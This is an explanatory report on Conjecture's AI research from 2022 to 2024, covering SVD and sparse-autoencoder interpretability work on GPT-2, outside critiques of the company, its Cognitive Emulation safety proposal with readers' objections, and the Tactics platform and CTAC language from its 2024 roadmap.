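To find out how common the themes were, the researchers spent about six hours labelling 960 directions by hand. They counted a direction as interpretable only if roughly 70–80% of its top tokens fitted one theme. They then had GPT-3 label directions in three sizes of GPT-2, and it found themes in about 70–80% of them. This figure is probably too high, because GPT-3 tended to assign themes to unrelated words and a second check caught only some of these mistakes. In the hand labels, the very first directions were hard to interpret and later ones became less clear, but GPT-3's labels showed no such pattern.

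The method could also edit a model. To remove a direction, the researchers subtracted its term from the matrix:

new M = M − s u vᵀ

Removing the fire direction from GPT-2 made the model much less likely to write "fire" where the word fit the text. Removing the ice direction made "fire" more likely. In the retrospective, Conjecture had asked for research that lets people do something new. This was only a small example, because many layers handle the same information, so removing one direction from one layer rarely changed the model's overall behaviour.

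SVD also can't return more directions than the matrix has dimensions, which is 768 in a typical matrix of GPT-2 Small. If the model stores 10,000 features by letting them overlap, SVD will miss most of them. A commenter suggested sparse coding, which can find more features than there are dimensions. Three of Conjecture's researchers were about to publish a test of it.

### The sparse autoencoder report

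Sharkey, Braun and Millidge published the test in mid-December 2022, in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. Superposition usually refers to features sharing neurons. The researchers expected only a few features to be active at any moment, in which case a second, much simpler network might be able to separate them.

This second network, a sparse autoencoder, takes in a list of activations x and tries to reproduce it in two steps:

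c = max(0, Wx + b)

reconstruction = Dc

W, b and D are numbers that the autoencoder learns. Each column of D is a direction that may represent a feature, and all the columns together form a dictionary. The list c says how much of each dictionary entry to use. Training minimises this loss:

loss = (1/h) ‖x − Dc‖² + (α/J) (|c₁| + |c₂| + … + |c_J|)

The first part is the reconstruction error, averaged over the h numbers in x. The second is a penalty for using the J dictionary entries. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could reproduce x well by mixing many entries together, without finding any real features. The setting α determines the strength of the penalty.

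Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so there is nothing to check the dictionary against. Sharkey and colleagues therefore began with artificial data. They chose 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space as the true features. Each data point was a mixture of about five of them in varying amounts. To make the data more realistic, they made some features more common than others and some more likely to occur together.

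They measured success by finding the dictionary entry closest to each true feature and averaging the similarities:

recovery = average over true features of (highest cosine similarity with any dictionary entry)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions are identical and 0 when they are at right angles. An autoencoder that recovered every feature exactly would score 1.

The autoencoder recovered nearly all the features, which slightly surprised the researchers. They had thought it might learn dictionary entries that reproduced the data well without matching the features behind it. The method worked across a range of settings, with values of α from about 0.03 to 0.3 and dictionaries up to eight times larger than the true number of features.

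#### From artificial data to a language model

The team then tried the method on a language model with 31 million parameters. Since they did not know the model's features, they needed indirect signs of success, one of which was agreement between dictionaries. There is only one correct set of entries and many incorrect ones, so two good dictionaries should match. This test worked on the artificial data, but on the language model the average similarity between dictionaries of different sizes never rose above about 0.4.

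With the artificial data, unused entries were another sign that the dictionary had become too large. None appeared in the language model's dictionaries, even at 102,400 entries. Taken at face value, this meant that the model stored more than 400 features for each of its 256 dimensions. The researchers urged great caution about this figure, but if it was right, extracting the features of a very large model might cost more than training it had.

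It was probably wrong, because the team had most likely not trained the autoencoders for long enough, as they reported in *A small update to the sparse coding interim research report* in April 2023. On a tiny model, a better-trained autoencoder gave results much closer to those from the artificial data. The team estimated that one layer with 64 neurons contained about 600 easy-to-label features, such as a full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr". Sharkey, Braun and Millidge had done most of this work in January and February, according to their slides, *Minor sparse coding update*.

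In a later review of the original post, Sharkey regretted publishing the estimate of 100,000 features, because many readers had taken it too seriously despite the warnings. Sharkey also called it "pretty silly" to have divided the penalty by the size of the dictionary, which weakened the penalty as dictionaries grew and made good settings harder to find.

### What became of the method

All three researchers had left Conjecture by June 2023, when outsiders published *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*. Conjecture's code was proprietary, so the outsiders wrote their own and shared it publicly, which made the method easier for others to build on.

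Sharkey later supervised a follow-up project at MATS, one of the programmes that Conjecture sponsored. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) came out of that project and was presented at a leading machine-learning conference. The AI company Anthropic published its own study in October 2023. It trained autoencoders on eight billion data points from a small language model and found many features that people could interpret.

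Conjecture can't take all the credit for this. Anthropic researchers commented on the December 2022 post that they were already working on something very similar. In the later review, Sharkey estimated that the post had brought progress forward by 0.1 to 4 months. That is still a good result for a preliminary report, and Sharkey argued that it partly justified the policy of publishing quickly.

The method also reached the scale Conjecture had hoped for at launch, models with many billions of parameters. *Understanding and steering Llama 3*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, applied sparse autoencoders to a model of that size. Goodfire called them the most successful tools of their kind so far, and the Conjecture report was the first source it cited.

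Later researchers have been more critical. Their main concern, which also led Conjecture's team to use artificial data, is that it is hard to tell whether an autoencoder has found the true features without knowing what they are. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) proposed comparing an autoencoder's dictionary with one that researchers build for a specific task using concepts they already know to be relevant.

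Two other results show why such a check is necessary. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) compared trained language models with models whose weights were still random. The usual quality scores for autoencoders were broadly similar for both. A random model hasn't learned anything about language, so a good score alone doesn't show that an autoencoder has found something the model learned.

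*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* reported a less encouraging result from artificial data than Conjecture's. Its autoencoders learned combinations of the true features instead of the features themselves, whatever penalty the researchers chose. That experiment used small trained networks, while Conjecture's team had mixed its features together directly. Whether an autoencoder recovers the true features therefore depends on how they came to overlap, which nobody knows for a real language model.

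The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate how much of a feature is present, even when it has found the right feature. For example, if the correct amount is 2 and the autoencoder minimises (x − 2)² + x, its estimate will be 1.5. Sharkey listed this among the method's unsolved problems, along with the possibility that the entries may be easy to separate without being the units that the network itself uses.

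By 2026, some researchers were returning to ideas closer to Conjecture's other work from that winter. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, a 2026 conference paper, describes sparse autoencoders as effective but resource-intensive and biased. It proposes decomposing weight matrices instead, which needs no training. *Beyond Components* (2025) used singular directions to find separate computations within a single part of a model. SVD is a standard tool, so these researchers may not have got the idea from Conjecture.

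There is also evidence that Millidge and Black missed something by looking mainly at the directions with the largest singular values. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2025) found that the smallest values also carry information that models learn in training.

The December 2022 report had ended with another possibility, building models without superposition in the first place. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026) explores a related idea. It studies models in which most connections are absent, with the expectation that their individual weights will be easier to understand.

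### Departures and an outside critique

Conjecture lost much of its first research team within about a year of its launch. The two people who wrote as janus left in late 2022, and many of the interpretability researchers left after the company turned to cognitive emulation. Anonymous critics writing as Omega described these departures in a long post on the Effective Altruism Forum on 12 June 2023.

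Omega agreed with Conjecture that the company's early research had achieved little. Conjecture thought it had polished its work too much, whereas Omega thought it published too readily. Omega found many of the posts hard to understand and thought they often left their assumptions unclear, used evidence selectively and did not state how confident the researchers were. It judged that all the public research combined would not make an acceptable workshop paper, a lower standard than a full conference paper. Conjecture had raised about $10 million and grown to at least 22 people. Omega recommended that it introduce internal peer review and stop hiring junior staff until it had a promising direction.

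These two diagnoses can be reconciled. A team can spend months presenting an idea without testing it, and *Simulators* contained little experimental evidence. Conjecture's researchers wrote the sparse autoencoder report quickly and called it unpolished, but they tested the method on data for which they knew the right answer and reported where it failed. Conjecture's new policy could therefore meet part of Omega's demand for rigour.

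Omega also questioned Leahy's trustworthiness, partly on the word of confidential sources. Readers had no way to check those claims.

Conjecture's leaders called the critique a "hit piece" and declined to answer it point by point. They agreed that the company's research output had been weak, and noted that they had said so publicly. They objected that Omega had criticised old strategies, had not engaged with the current one, and had relied mostly on confidential discussions about funding. Omega replied that more than 90% of the critique came from public information and the critics' own views, and that Conjecture had published too little about its new direction for anyone to assess it. Conjecture offered to respond in detail if Omega rewrote the piece as a set of questions or made it more balanced. Omega made some edits but did not rewrite it.

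A commenter with no stake in Conjecture defended its research more specifically than the company had. The commenter argued that a group trying many risky ideas will mostly fail, so critics should judge how it chooses and drops projects, and also knew several independent researchers who had changed direction because of the SVD and sparse autoencoder posts. Omega asked how anyone could evaluate such a group if not by its results, and thought $10 million and 20 people was a lot to support on speculation.

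Omega's question was reasonable in June 2023, when the sparse autoencoder work was six months old and had not yet led to a major paper. Two papers published that autumn made the method well known. They strengthen the case for the research Conjecture published after its retrospective, though the people who did that research were working elsewhere by then.

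## The February 2023 cognitive emulation proposal

On 25 February, Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) introduced CoEm as the company's new "primary safety proposal and research direction". Developers would make AI understandable by building it from parts they understood from the start, instead of working out what a network does after training it. At the time, Conjecture's interpretability researchers were still improving their sparse autoencoders.

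Conjecture's goal was to build "predictably boundable systems, not directly aligned AGIs". A system is boundable if people understand how it works well enough to limit in advance what it can do and what effects it can have. Conjecture thought building such systems would be far simpler than building an aligned AGI, and a useful step towards one.

The post is short and has no experiments, code or timetable, so most of its promises are implied. Conjecture wrote that it would withhold most technical details for now because other developers were racing to build the most powerful and general AI they could. The company did not claim to have invented the ideas, and named the interpretability researcher Chris Olah and the research organisation Ought among those who had proposed similar ones.

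### Good at chess for human reasons

Conjecture wanted systems that are "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". A program can beat any person at chess using methods no person could follow, in which case its developers can predict little about its next move from knowing how people play. If a program gets good results through steps a person might take, developers can still use their experience with people to predict its behaviour. The company gave five principles for building such systems.

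Conjecture wanted to reproduce the logical steps of human thought, not scan brains or simulate neurons. Either a neural network or ordinary code could carry out a step, as long as it produced what a human mind would logically produce. The step also must not "leak", which means that nothing unexpected happens in the background unless the developers have marked the place where it might. Conjecture compared this to the programming language Rust, which protects programmers from certain memory errors by default and requires them to write the keyword "unsafe" around any code without that protection.

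This makes a CoEm different from an "em", the economist Robin Hanson's word for a simulated human brain. People who consider ems safe trust the copying process, since a faithful copy should act like the original person, even though the copy is still a black box. People would trust the CoEm itself because they could inspect it.

Conjecture also said developers should minimise "Magic", its word for computation that works without anyone knowing why. This includes most of modern machine learning and a lot of human intuition. AI companies usually make their systems more capable by adding computing power to networks they do not understand, so each gain in ability brings more Magic. Conjecture expected that useful systems would always need some Magic, but it wanted developers to keep track of where it was and why it was there.

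Conjecture also wanted developers to be able to predict, track and bound a system's capabilities. Users discovered many of GPT-3's abilities long after its release. Researchers can forecast fairly well how a network's average error will fall as the network grows, but Conjecture thought they could not tell from these trends which abilities would appear. A developer could therefore move from harmless capabilities to dangerous ones without noticing.

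Conjecture considered the human range safe. It argued that people know from long experience when other people behave acceptably and roughly how bad their failures get. Laws and regulations also assume that nobody is vastly more capable than a person. Conjecture did not think that people are inherently safe, or that a human mind would stay stable under extreme conditions.

Conjecture gave a test for this principle. In any scheme that involves people, someone should be able to replace those people with CoEms without breaking the scheme or drastically changing its behaviour. The company called this a good way to tell a CoEm from "just slightly fancier unaligned AGI".

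The test is demanding because a system could be as careful as a person and still fail it. Suppose a bank requires two clerks to approve each large payment, because two people rarely make the same mistake. If the bank replaces both clerks with copies of one equally careful system, the copies may make the same mistakes, and the safeguard would be lost. The test would also be hard to run. Conjecture did not specify which schemes to try or how large a change counts as drastic, and no number of successful swaps would cover "any scheme".

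Finally, people should be able to retarget a CoEm to different tasks. Conjecture described humans as roughly "corrigible", an alignment term for systems that let people correct and redirect them. For example, employers can pay workers to do many kinds of job, and speedrunners put enormous effort into finishing a video game slightly faster. Conjecture expected this flexibility to come fairly naturally with human-like thinking, and thought developers could largely leave out emotions, values and desires.

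A finished CoEm should then have five properties:

1. Its building blocks, whether machine learning or other software, are ones that people can understand, discover and implement.
2. It contains little enough Magic that people can put limits on its capabilities and their possible consequences.
3. People understand it well enough to be sure that its behaviour and capabilities will not suddenly change.
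4. It operates in a roughly human range and, when in doubt, fails in human-like ways.
5. People can direct it at many useful problems, and it does not drift into dangerous behaviour as long as the user is careful.

CoEm was supposed to make it possible for a careful user to avoid a disaster, but Conjecture acknowledged that a malicious or negligent user could still cause one.

### The reasoning trace

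Leahy gave some of the missing detail on two podcasts: the Future of Life Institute's *Connor Leahy on AGI and Cognitive Emulation* (2023) on 13 April and Clearer Thinking's *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023) on 22 June.

In June Leahy first summarised CoEm as systems "as smart as humans and no smarter". The host, Spencer Greenberg, objected that software was already superhuman in some areas, since the chess program Deep Blue played better than people and ChatGPT had read more than anyone alive. Leahy agreed that the phrase was poor and replaced it with "solves problems the way humans solve them". He added that a CoEm would be superhuman in some respects, since it would not sleep or have emotional problems.

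The new wording makes the bound harder to check, because test scores can show whether a system does better than people at a task, but not whether it solved the task as a person would. Leahy proposed a causal trace to show that.

Someone who cannot program has no way to tell whether code written by GPT-4 does what they wanted or hides something harmful. GPT-4 will explain its code on request, but if the user deletes the explanation and asks again, it may give a completely different one, so the explanation need not reflect how the model arrived at the code. A CoEm would deliver the program with a record of the steps that actually led to it, including the facts it used, the inferences it drew and the evidence for each decision. The user could inspect the support for any step.

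Leahy thought this was possible because science and engineering already work this way. He did not fully understand his own computer, but thousands of people had coordinated to build it, which required them to explain their work to one another. In principle, he could follow their reasoning from the finished machine back to the physics of transistors. Humans had to be able to understand every step, or engineers could not have taught it to others or built on it.

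Leahy called a CoEm a system rather than a model because neural networks would be only some of its parts. It would not be an agent and would have no personality or aims. A person would decide what to use it for. He said it should make one person as productive as 1,001 AGIs, not turn them into a single AGI a thousand times smarter. A CoEm would not be able to invent any technology that the mathematician John von Neumann could not have invented.

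### A deadline without a date

Conjecture's case for CoEm as a safety strategy rests on four premises:

1. Developers can build useful systems that stay within a human range of ability.
2. They can do so before anyone deploys the first AGI.
3. These systems would greatly speed up alignment research, including work on methods for AI far beyond human ability.
4. That research would be enough to end the "acute risk period", roughly the time when people can build dangerous AI but do not know how to make it safe.

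Conjecture also described CoEm as a path to AGI, so "the first AGI" presumably means one that somebody else builds by ordinary methods.

The company wrote of ending the acute risk period "before the first AGI is deployed". This is stricter than having a CoEm ready by then, because researchers would also need time to use it:

time to build a CoEm + time for the research it speeds up < time until the first AGI

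This sets a deadline without giving a date. The deadline depends mostly on Conjecture's competitors, so it could move closer even if the company's own work went perfectly.

*Conjecture internal survey* (Sala, 2023) reported answers that 23 employees gave in April 2023. Eighteen of them estimated the year by which AGI was as likely as not to have arrived. Their answers ranged from 2027 to 2035, and the most common were 2030 and 2035.

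Respondents also gave the year by which they saw a 25% chance of AGI, and none put it later than 2030. Even if Conjecture had completed the whole plan in 2030, all 18 would have given it at most about a three-in-four chance of being finished before AGI. Their estimates of the year by which AGI was 75% likely varied much more, from 2029 to 2300, with a median of 2039.

Sala warned that respondents had probably leaned towards the forecast on Metaculus, a prediction website whose question the survey borrowed and whose users expected AGI in 2031. Respondents may also have set their 25% and 75% points carelessly. A reader of the version that Conjecture posted on LessWrong noted that a company founded on the belief that AGI is near will attract people who agree. That bias is a good reason not to treat the survey as evidence of when AGI will arrive. It matters less for judging the plan, because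 the survey still shows how much time the people working on the plan thought they had.

Twenty-two people estimated the chance that humans would fail to control advanced AI, causing extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. The median estimate was 70%, rising to 80% when the question included deliberate misuse. Nobody answered below 10% to either question. Neither question had a time limit, and the answers accounted for any benefit from safety work by Conjecture and others.

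### Objections and replies

#### No concrete research path

Many readers wanted to know what Conjecture was going to do. One commenter on the forum version of *Cognitive Emulation* asked for a concrete line of research. Another guessed that the company planned a lot of interpretability work. A third described the post as a list of things one would want from safe AI, without an explanation of how to achieve them.

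On 9 March 2023 three outside researchers published their own list, *Questions about Conjecure’s CoEm proposal*. They asked what the building blocks were, which past work had shown how to build powerful systems that people could understand, and how Conjecture meant to minimise Magic. They also asked how many researchers would work on the agenda and requested an example of an experiment that would be part of it.

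Someone replying for Conjecture thanked the three researchers and promised a follow-up post "in the next couple of weeks". Another reader later asked whether it was still coming and got no answer in the thread. Conjecture's policy on infohazards may partly explain the silence. The researchers had anticipated this and hoped the company could answer some of the questions without revealing anything dangerous. A competitor would have learned little from the size of the team, for example.

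One of their questions was why understanding a CoEm today would tell anyone what it could do later. They gave the example of neuroscientists who fully understood the brain of a two-year-old, and who could work out what the child can do now but not necessarily what the same brain will be able to do at thirty. Charlotte, one of the three, argued that humans and advanced AIs can both carry out any computation in principle, so forecasters need to predict whether a system can do a task in a reasonable time with few enough errors, and how this changes as it learns. She thought that would be about as hard for an understandable system as for any other.

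Users would combine a CoEm's parts in new ways, and limiting what each part can do does not automatically limit what the whole can do. This would be true even if the CoEm did not keep learning after its developers finished it, which Conjecture could have offered as a reply.

#### Slower than mainstream AI

Conjecture called CoEm "a slower path to get to AGI" and explained why by comparing two chess programs. Deep Blue needed a lot of custom work from its human developers. AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, is a far stronger player and in some sense a simpler program. CoEm would put human knowledge back into the development process, so Conjecture was choosing something like Deep Blue's approach in a field where AlphaZero's had been more successful.

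Commenters asked why anyone would adopt such a system if a more capable one was available. One thought it was far too late to start, and that the project would need "huge miracles" to finish in time. Another answered with the example of the human genome, which a second team began sequencing almost seven years after the first. The second team used a different technology and finished at about the same time. The example shows that a project that starts late can still finish in time, but the second team had a faster method, while Conjecture expected its own to be slower.

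A third commenter, who had studied neuroscience, guessed that the project would take 10 to 15 years and that mainstream AI would become catastrophically dangerous within about five. The 10-to-15-year estimate deserves little weight, because the commenter was thinking of brain-inspired AI, which Conjecture had ruled out. But the commenter also complained that Conjecture had not mentioned that it would need someone to buy it time. Leahy addressed that need in June, when he told Clearer Thinking's listeners that governments should stop companies from racing to build AGI.

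A former intern gave a fuller answer in *My guess at Conjecture's vision*, which LessWrong's index credits to Alexandre Variengien. He wrote the first version during an internship in the summer of 2023 and published it in February 2024, after people at Conjecture had commented on a draft. By this account, most safety researchers try to keep the "alignment tax", the extra cost of making AI safe, low enough for AI companies to accept. The CoEm agenda dropped that constraint. It assumed that international rules would give developers full control over how they built AI and prevent anyone else from building a cheaper, unsafe system.

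On this reading, CoEm does not have to be fast, but the argument depends on a fifth premise, that governments will hold back everyone who uses faster methods. If they do not, the plan fails even if the technology works.

Life at Conjecture had also suggested to Variengien that the company's agenda was not purely technical. Variengien concluded that its larger aim was to challenge the assumption that AI would inevitably consist of ever larger black boxes. CoEm gave the company an alternative to point to. Any change that moved reasoning out of a large model and into small steps that people could check would count as progress. The short-term goal was only to show that bounding a system was possible.

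This was one intern's reconstruction, though Conjecture gave it positive feedback. If it is right, secrecy was especially harmful to CoEm, because an alternative will persuade few people outside a company until they can see it work. Private results can still be useful to the company's own researchers.

Commenters disagreed about whether a small company should take such a gamble. One had valued Conjecture's earlier research because other people could build on it, and expected CoEm to have an impact only if the company was extraordinarily successful. Another thought this counted in the project's favour, because few people attempt projects that will either fail or matter enormously.

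#### Human intuition is opaque too

A commenter who plays chess at a modest level used Conjecture's own chess example to argue against it. In the commenter's experience, good moves come mostly from an intuition that nobody can put into words, plus a little looking ahead. Players train this intuition by solving puzzles and playing many games. AlphaZero seemed to the commenter to play in much the same way, because it relies on a trained network and a search. A faithful emulation of a human chess player might therefore be the kind of opaque system that Conjecture wanted to avoid.

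Greenberg made a similar point about science, saying that researchers often follow hunches they cannot justify and that their reasoning becomes clear only when they defend a result to others. Leahy largely agreed. He thought it might take 50 years of research to reproduce intuition cleanly, so a CoEm would use language models for the parts that rely on intuition.

But he also thought people overrated intuition. He argued that most science and engineering happens on paper, between people and in institutions. People can only share what fits into language, which carries far less information than a brain does, and they can keep only about seven things in mind at once. He concluded that the methods people use to coordinate must be fairly simple, and he wanted to emulate those methods.

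This changes what a CoEm would emulate, from an individual thinker to something more like a research community. It also limits what the trace can explain. If a language model inside a CoEm suggests that a certain compound might slow a disease, the trace can show that later steps relied on the suggestion, but not why the model made it. That may not matter if a later experiment tests the compound. If a suggestion isn't tested, as with a hunch about which problem to study next, the user has to trust it despite knowing where the Magic is.

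#### One mind is too few, and a million may be too many

Another commenter observed that a single human-level system running at human speed offers little more than hiring somebody would, and one more researcher would not solve alignment. A thousand copies running at a thousand times human speed would do a million years of work every year, but that would be a completely different kind of system, and people's experience of living with each other would be a poor guide to it. A reader of *Questions about Conjecure's CoEm proposal* raised a milder version of the problem, asking whether an AI that writes long texts in seconds, around the clock, is still within the human range.

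Leahy seems to have wanted many AGIs, since he gave a figure of 1,001. But earlier in the same interview he had said that 1,000 AI systems with von Neumann's intellect and no conscience could probably destroy the world, or at least start a third world war. A CoEm was supposed to be different because it would have no goals of its own, but Leahy expected that users could easily break this protection. The program AutoGPT ran GPT-4 in a loop so that it could plan and act by itself. Leahy said "you die" if someone does the same with a CoEm and tells it to build nanotechnology.

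Conjecture had also relied on people's long experience of building safe and beneficial systems out of human beings. Wei Dai, commenting on Conjecture's post, doubted that people know how to do this, and gave the example of corporations whose leaders race to build AI. Conjecture had given the same race as its reason for secrecy. Another commenter replied that food and medicine are much safer than they were in Victorian times. Both are right about their own examples, but Wei Dai's is a problem for CoEm because its first users would probably be AI companies.

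#### The limits would be easy to remove

An outside reader discussed this problem in *A response to Conjecture's CoEm proposal*, a post from 24 April 2023 that quotes Leahy's interview with the Future of Life Institute. Leahy said in the interview that one could probably make a CoEm superhumanly intelligent just by "changing variables", and that the safety argument would then no longer hold.

A CoEm would therefore need protection from thieves and careless users. In June Leahy called for security at the level of a nation state and imagined a 200-page manual of things not to do. In April he had said that Conjecture might use a working system to produce huge amounts of economic value, offer people whatever they wanted if they agreed not to build AGI, and join forces with one or more governments to keep the system secure.

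The reader wondered whether this was a safer kind of AI or "just another horse entering the race". To outsiders, a secret CoEm would look much like any other company's secret model. News that it worked might also lead competitors to copy the design without the precautions. Conjecture had wanted people to be able to trust the system by inspecting it, but secrecy would require most people to trust the company instead.

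### What the plan required and what appeared by the end of 2023

Conjecture stated few deliverables for CoEm. It committed to the new research direction and promised the follow-up post in March. It only implied the other four deliverables in the table.

| Deliverable | Stated or implied | Public trace by the end of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Work on CoEm as the main research direction | Stated | Leahy's interviews, but no research results |
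| A post answering readers' questions within weeks | Stated | None |
| A prototype | Implied | None |
| A method for bounding capabilities | Implied | The idea of a causal trace, without a method for producing one |
| Evidence that CoEm could compete with mainstream AI | Implied | None |
| Alignment research done with CoEms before the first AGI | Implied | None, but not yet due |

This report counts the promised follow-up post as unreported. The forum version of Conjecture's proposal lists several dozen later posts and comments that link to it. The list includes two sets of questions from outsiders, but no title that looks like the promised reply. Leahy discussed some of the same topics in interviews, so a generous reader could count the promise as partly kept.

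A prototype may have existed in private. In February 2024 Leahy described the method more concretely. He wrote that Conjecture broke tasks into simple operations and built combinations of language models and ordinary software to carry them out. It used special training, artificial data and supporting code to make each operation work "with perfect accuracy", then joined the operations together for harder tasks. Leahy wrote that a CoEm might write worse poetry than GPT-4 but would complete ten simple tasks in order every time.

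Near-perfect accuracy matters because the risk of failure grows with the number of steps. If each step works 99% of the time, a chain of ten steps succeeds about 90% of the time, and a chain of 100 only 37%. Leahy published no measurements showing how close Conjecture had come to that accuracy, though he wrote that the company was already working with its first enterprise customers.

He also gave a new reason why anyone would choose CoEm. He argued that businesses care more about software that reliably does what they ask than about general brilliance. If so, CoEm could win customers without governments first restricting its rivals, at least for routine work. But a reliable system is not necessarily a bounded one, because it could carry out every instruction perfectly and still be capable of things its developers had not foreseen.

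By Leahy's account, the first ideas for CoEm dated from late summer 2022, and after early 2023 Conjecture needed another year of incremental work to be sure of its direction. The company had therefore announced its primary safety proposal about a year before it was sure the direction was right. Many of its staff expected AGI in 2030, so that year was a large part of the time they thought they had. CoEm was the last phase of the roadmap Conjecture published in December 2024.

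## The December 2024 roadmap for cognitive software

### Twenty-one months between plans

On 2 December 2024, 21 months after the CoEm proposal, *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024) set out five phases of work for "2025 and beyond". Between the two, Conjecture had published a short anniversary post by Leahy, but no review comparable to that of November 2022.

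After the transcription service Verbalize, Conjecture turned towards business customers. Its web page *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (July 2023) describes the planned product, "libraries of human-level AI macros". A macro is a small program that automates a routine task. Language models would do only the parts that needed them, and users could read and change each step. This partly answered outside researchers' question from March about what the building blocks of a CoEm would be. Conjecture also wrote that, to its knowledge, CoEm was the only AI architecture that both limited what a system could do and made it reason in ways people could understand. The page has no demonstration or measurements to support this.

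According to Leahy, the company had its first enterprise customers by February 2024. On an undated product page still online in August 2025, Conjecture offered custom systems to "select enterprise partners" but did not name any.

The roadmap contains no figures for revenue, customers or investment. Leahy and Alfour asked for funding for one expensive line of research, and Leahy told a reader that he could not afford the computers or staff for it. Conjecture had planned at launch to fund its research through products, but by late 2024 the products were not earning enough to pay for at least one project the company wanted to pursue.

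### More ability, no more understanding

Leahy and Alfour argued that AI developers can make a neural network more capable by adding data and computing power, without learning more about how it works. In most other fields, people have to understand something better before they can do more with it. Someone who builds a faster and more manoeuvrable aeroplane than anyone else, for example, presumably knows more about aeroplanes.

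Conjecture argued that "software senescence" naturally limits the growth of ordinary software. Programmers who keep adding features without managing the complexity eventually reach a point where every change breaks something else. To illustrate this, Conjecture cited a description of Oracle's database by an anonymous forum user who claimed to have worked on it. According to this user, the program had millions of lines of code and thousands of interacting settings. After changing a single line, an engineer had to run millions of tests, which took days, and then fix the thousands that failed.

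Leahy and Alfour thought AI developers were in a worse position than Oracle's engineers, who could at least test one part of the program by itself. AI developers mostly test the whole model with sets of questions. A change that improves one score may lower another, and nobody can predict when. Not understanding a model also doesn't stop developers from making it more capable. Leahy and Alfour compared the result to cancer, and saw early signs of it in social media feeds and in the fake pictures that crowd out real ones in image searches.

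The roadmap also argued that complexity makes it harder to hold people responsible for what software does. Suppose a programmer at Facebook added a line of code that made posts by an ethnic minority less visible. A court could find the line and the people who approved it. If a neural network learned to do the same, there would be no such line, and the company could blame "the algorithm".

The diagnosis overstates how opaque networks are. Leahy and Alfour wrote that people can't look inside them at all, but two years earlier Conjecture's own researchers had found a direction in GPT-2 that represented fire and had changed the model's output by removing it. The main point still holds, because finding some features is far from being able to test each part of a model separately.

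Their remedy was to treat AI as software that people have to design, test and maintain. They gave three examples of good practice from the 1960s and 1970s. The Unix philosophy favours small programs that work together. The relational model gave databases a simple logical structure that most still use. Type systems catch many mistakes, such as adding a number to a name, before a program runs.

All three were ways of organising code that people could read. A program that calls a language model still contains a part that nobody can read, however well programmers organise the rest. The remedy would therefore confine what Conjecture called Magic to known places. This was also one of the aims of the CoEm proposal.

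None of the five phases has a date. Leahy and Alfour called the roadmap a sketch that would change and said work on several phases was already going on in parallel.

### Phase 1: the Tactics platform

The first phase was a website, Tactics, where developers could write and run programs that use language models. Leahy and Alfour wrote that infrastructure had been a bigger bottleneck for their staff than research ideas. Whenever staff wanted to turn an experiment into a usable app, they spent a lot of time on databases, logins and servers. Conjecture had rated its software for running language models highly in November 2022, so the problem seems to have been in the programs staff wrote around the models.

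The roadmap's example of a complete program, or "tactic", is one line long:

`selected_animal = $do("give me a random fluffy mammal")`

The `$do` command sends the text in quotation marks to a language model. The program waits for the reply, which might be "alpaca", and stores it in a variable called `selected_animal`, which later lines can use like any other variable. Tactics also gives the program a web address so that a website or another program can run it. The developer doesn't have to set up a server and can switch to a different company's model in the settings.

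The word "random" is the weak point in this line. Edwards (2024), in *Build a Simple Game with Tactics!*, used nearly the same command in a guessing game that Conjecture published on 13 December. The model picks an animal, a second call generates a fact about it, and the player has three lives to guess the answer. Edwards turned up the setting that makes a model's output more varied, but warned that the default model, Llama 3, was "absolutely obsessed with Kangaroos", and suggested asking the model for a batch of animals and using the platform's random-number function to pick one.

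This small repair illustrates what Leahy and Alfour meant by cognitive software. A language model can name animals, which would be tedious to program by hand, but it is bad at choosing at random. A developer who knows this can leave the choice to ordinary code, which does it well. Edwards had to find the problem himself by noticing the kangaroos, since nothing in the platform revealed it.

Three days after the roadmap, Alfour (2024) described a more complete app in *Building an Infinite Craft clone with Tactics*. The app is a game in which players combine words to make new ones and try to reach "house" in as few steps as possible. When Alfour combined "earth" and "wind", the model returned "dust". The platform kept a list of the words each player had discovered, which stopped players from cheating by entering other words. It could also store the result of each combination, so the next player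 to try the same pair would get the same answer without another model call.

Alfour wrote that Tactics was "in alpha", an early test stage, and its documentation was "a bit iffy". But the platform existed and the apps worked. Phase 1 was more about convenience than safety, since a developer can build an app faster on Tactics without understanding the model any better.

### Phase 2: the CTAC language

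Developers wrote their tactics in CTAC ("Cognitive TACtics"), a programming language that Conjecture had designed. Leahy and Alfour presented language design as an answer to the alignment problem on a small scale, because a programming language lets people tell a computer what they want and get it. They gave three reasons for not just adding functions to an existing language: popular languages have decades of accumulated complexity, some features are very hard to add from outside, and Conjecture wanted to experiment with new basic operations, which is easier for a company that controls the whole language.

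Their main example of the second reason came from Coq, a proof assistant (a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof). Mathematicians give Coq commands called tactics, and it keeps track of what they have assumed and what they still have to prove. A mathematician who isn't sure that a tactic will work can put `try` in front of it. If the tactic fails, Coq restores the proof to its state before the attempt. Leahy and Alfour wrote that Coq then tries again, but it actually moves on to the next command.

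The same command could be useful in a program that reads invoices. The program uses a model to copy ten amounts from an invoice, adds each one to the company's accounts, and then compares their sum with the printed total. If the two differ, the model has misread something and the accounts contain wrong figures. In most languages, the programmer has to write code to undo each change. With a command like `try`, the language would restore the accounts automatically, and the program could pass the invoice to a person.

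The comparison with Coq has two limits:

- Coq always knows whether a tactic has failed, because it checks every step. A language model returns text whether it is right or wrong. The invoice program can detect a mistake only because the printed total gives it something to check against, and many tasks have nothing like that.
- Restoring a program's state undoes only what happened inside the program. It can't take back an email.

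Leahy and Alfour wanted other commands for working with models. One would combine the results of running a tactic on, say, 20 websites. Another would choose the most relevant tactic for a situation. A third would review the program's recent steps and stop it until a person had checked them. They also suggested `reflect`, which would have a program write comments on its own recent steps, and `reify`, which would turn a record of such steps into a new tactic. The language might also track how uncertain each result was.

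The code in the two tutorials uses none of these. It looks much like JavaScript, with built-in commands for calling a model and storing data. Leahy and Alfour called CTAC "an early proof of concept" that was far from complete.

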